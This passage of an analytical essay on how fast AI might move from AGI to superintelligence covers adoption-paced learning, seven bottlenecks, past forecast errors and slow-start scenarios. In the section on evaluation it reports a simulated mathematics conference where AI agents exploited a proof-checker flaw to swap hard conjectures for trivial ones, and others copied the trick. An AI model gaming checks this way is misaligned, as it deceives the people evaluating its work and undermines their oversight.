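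### Learning at the pace of adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor reject a fast takeoff. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They do not expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent, because improving its own design can't remove obstacles in the outside world.

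*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's July keynote, divides the process into four stages. Developers improve AI's capabilities, companies build products, the first users adopt them, and organisations then rearrange their work. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners first put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. It took them 40 years to learn to send power wherever it was useful and to reorganise the factory around the assembly line.

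Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI has to gain experience through use. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan writes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now needs to learn by doing. Prospect magazine gives one of their examples, a self-driving car that has to avoid a box falling off a lorry. Such events are so rare that a car may need thousands of hours on the road to encounter one.

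However, adoption is already wide enough to supply many hours. According to Narayanan's slides, between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours involve generative AI. Americans work roughly 290 billion hours a year, so even the lower figure comes to more than a billion hours, over a thousand times the million in the illustration. The main things developers lack are information about whether the AI's work turned out well and permission to train on it.

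An AI could learn today's jobs before the whole economy reorganises. For example, it could learn bookkeeping from the first few thousand firms that use it. The argument that it must wait is more convincing for jobs that don't exist yet, since nobody could have learned to manage an assembly line in a factory built around a steam engine.

In some fields, there may be little left to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, because most of the remaining error is chance. If they are right, AI could match the best forecasters but never clearly surpass them, however quickly it learned.

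Narayanan said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. Even then, he did not expect everyone to lose their jobs suddenly.

### Seven possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that could slow or stop progress from AGI to superintelligence and, for each, something that might counter it. They do not claim to know which will matter.

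| Bottleneck | Possible counter | Connection with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | Simulations, AI-generated data, methods that need less data | Direct |
| Rising demand for money, energy and materials | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction | None |
| Neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods, found with AI's help | None, unless the new method learns differently |
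| Research gets harder | AI researchers who choose better experiments | Partial, since experiments take time |
| AI can't form new concepts | Large groups of AI systems, learning by interaction | Direct |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman work | AI that creates tests and helps people judge | Direct |
| People deliberately slow development | Economic, political and military competition | Indirect, through less use |

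The fifth obstacle, which they call the abstraction barrier, is the most speculative. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think this model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. People formed these ideas slowly, by observing the world and testing explanations. If AI must do the same to go beyond human concepts, its progress will depend on the speed of experiments.

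No individual human went from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. That took many people more than two centuries, and an AGI would start with everything they found. The barrier could limit how far AI goes beyond present-day science, but it is a weaker reason to expect AI to have trouble surpassing today's experts at work that uses familiar concepts. Genewein and colleagues also note that many human-level systems working together could be superintelligent even if no single one was.

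The evaluation problem is more immediate. They describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. People could recognise this cheating afterwards, but if a system's business strategy were better than any expert could devise, experts might be unable to tell it from one that only looked impressive. More practice scored by those experts would then make the system better at impressing them.

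### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. People with the best records in forecasting world events underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

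The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. On FrontierMath, Todd expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best model had reached 94% by September 2026.

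Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time.

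Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median predictions for 2025 benchmark results were fairly close. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasters guessed 20 percentage points too low.

This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume progress on measurable tasks will soon slow down. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because the forecasts covered systems short of AGI and the main capability measures were mathematics, programming and other tasks that a computer can check. Todd reports no results on how quickly AI was improving at management, negotiation or drug development.

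Most forecasters also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd finds none. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 4% most had predicted. So far, capabilities have grown much faster than their economic effects, as Davidson expected.

### When a slow start slows the whole takeoff

The first table shows how much an AI could gain by improving its own learning before it turned to other fields. Suppose it spends a year on this and does no office work. At the end of the year, it needs a tenth of the hours and 5 rounds instead of 20. It then masters office work in 5 months, which is 17 months after the start, compared with 20 months if it had begun office work immediately with its original learning ability. In drug development, the same year of preparation would cut the total from 20 years to 6. Anyone who tested the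 system only on office work during that first year would see no takeoff.

The result in this example depends on what improves. If the AI needed only a tenth of the hours but still needed 20 rounds, office work would take 32 months in total, and the year of preparation would have been wasted. Sample efficiency on text is relatively easy to measure and improve. It is much less certain that the same improvements would also help a system learn more from each business decision or clinical trial.

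A slow start would also slow the whole takeoff if AI research itself required experience that takes a long time to gain, such as years of practice at choosing good research directions. Takeoff could also be slow if the returns to research effort were too low for progress to accelerate, or if a shortage of chips limited the gains from better software. With a chip shortage, the pace would depend on how fast people and robots could build factories.

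Even a large improvement in learning might not spread to other fields. If developers still had to prepare separate tasks and graders for each occupation, as in the field-by-field view, progress would depend on how many occupations they could prepare for at once. And if AI could get the necessary experience only from real use, it couldn't learn any job that laws or company policies kept it out of.

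The remaining condition is how many slow-to-learn fields an AI must master to count as superintelligent. An AI might surpass people in 900 of 1,000 fields of cognitive work within two years and in the other 100 only after ten. Takeoff would then last two years if "nearly all" means 90% of fields, and ten years if it means 95%.
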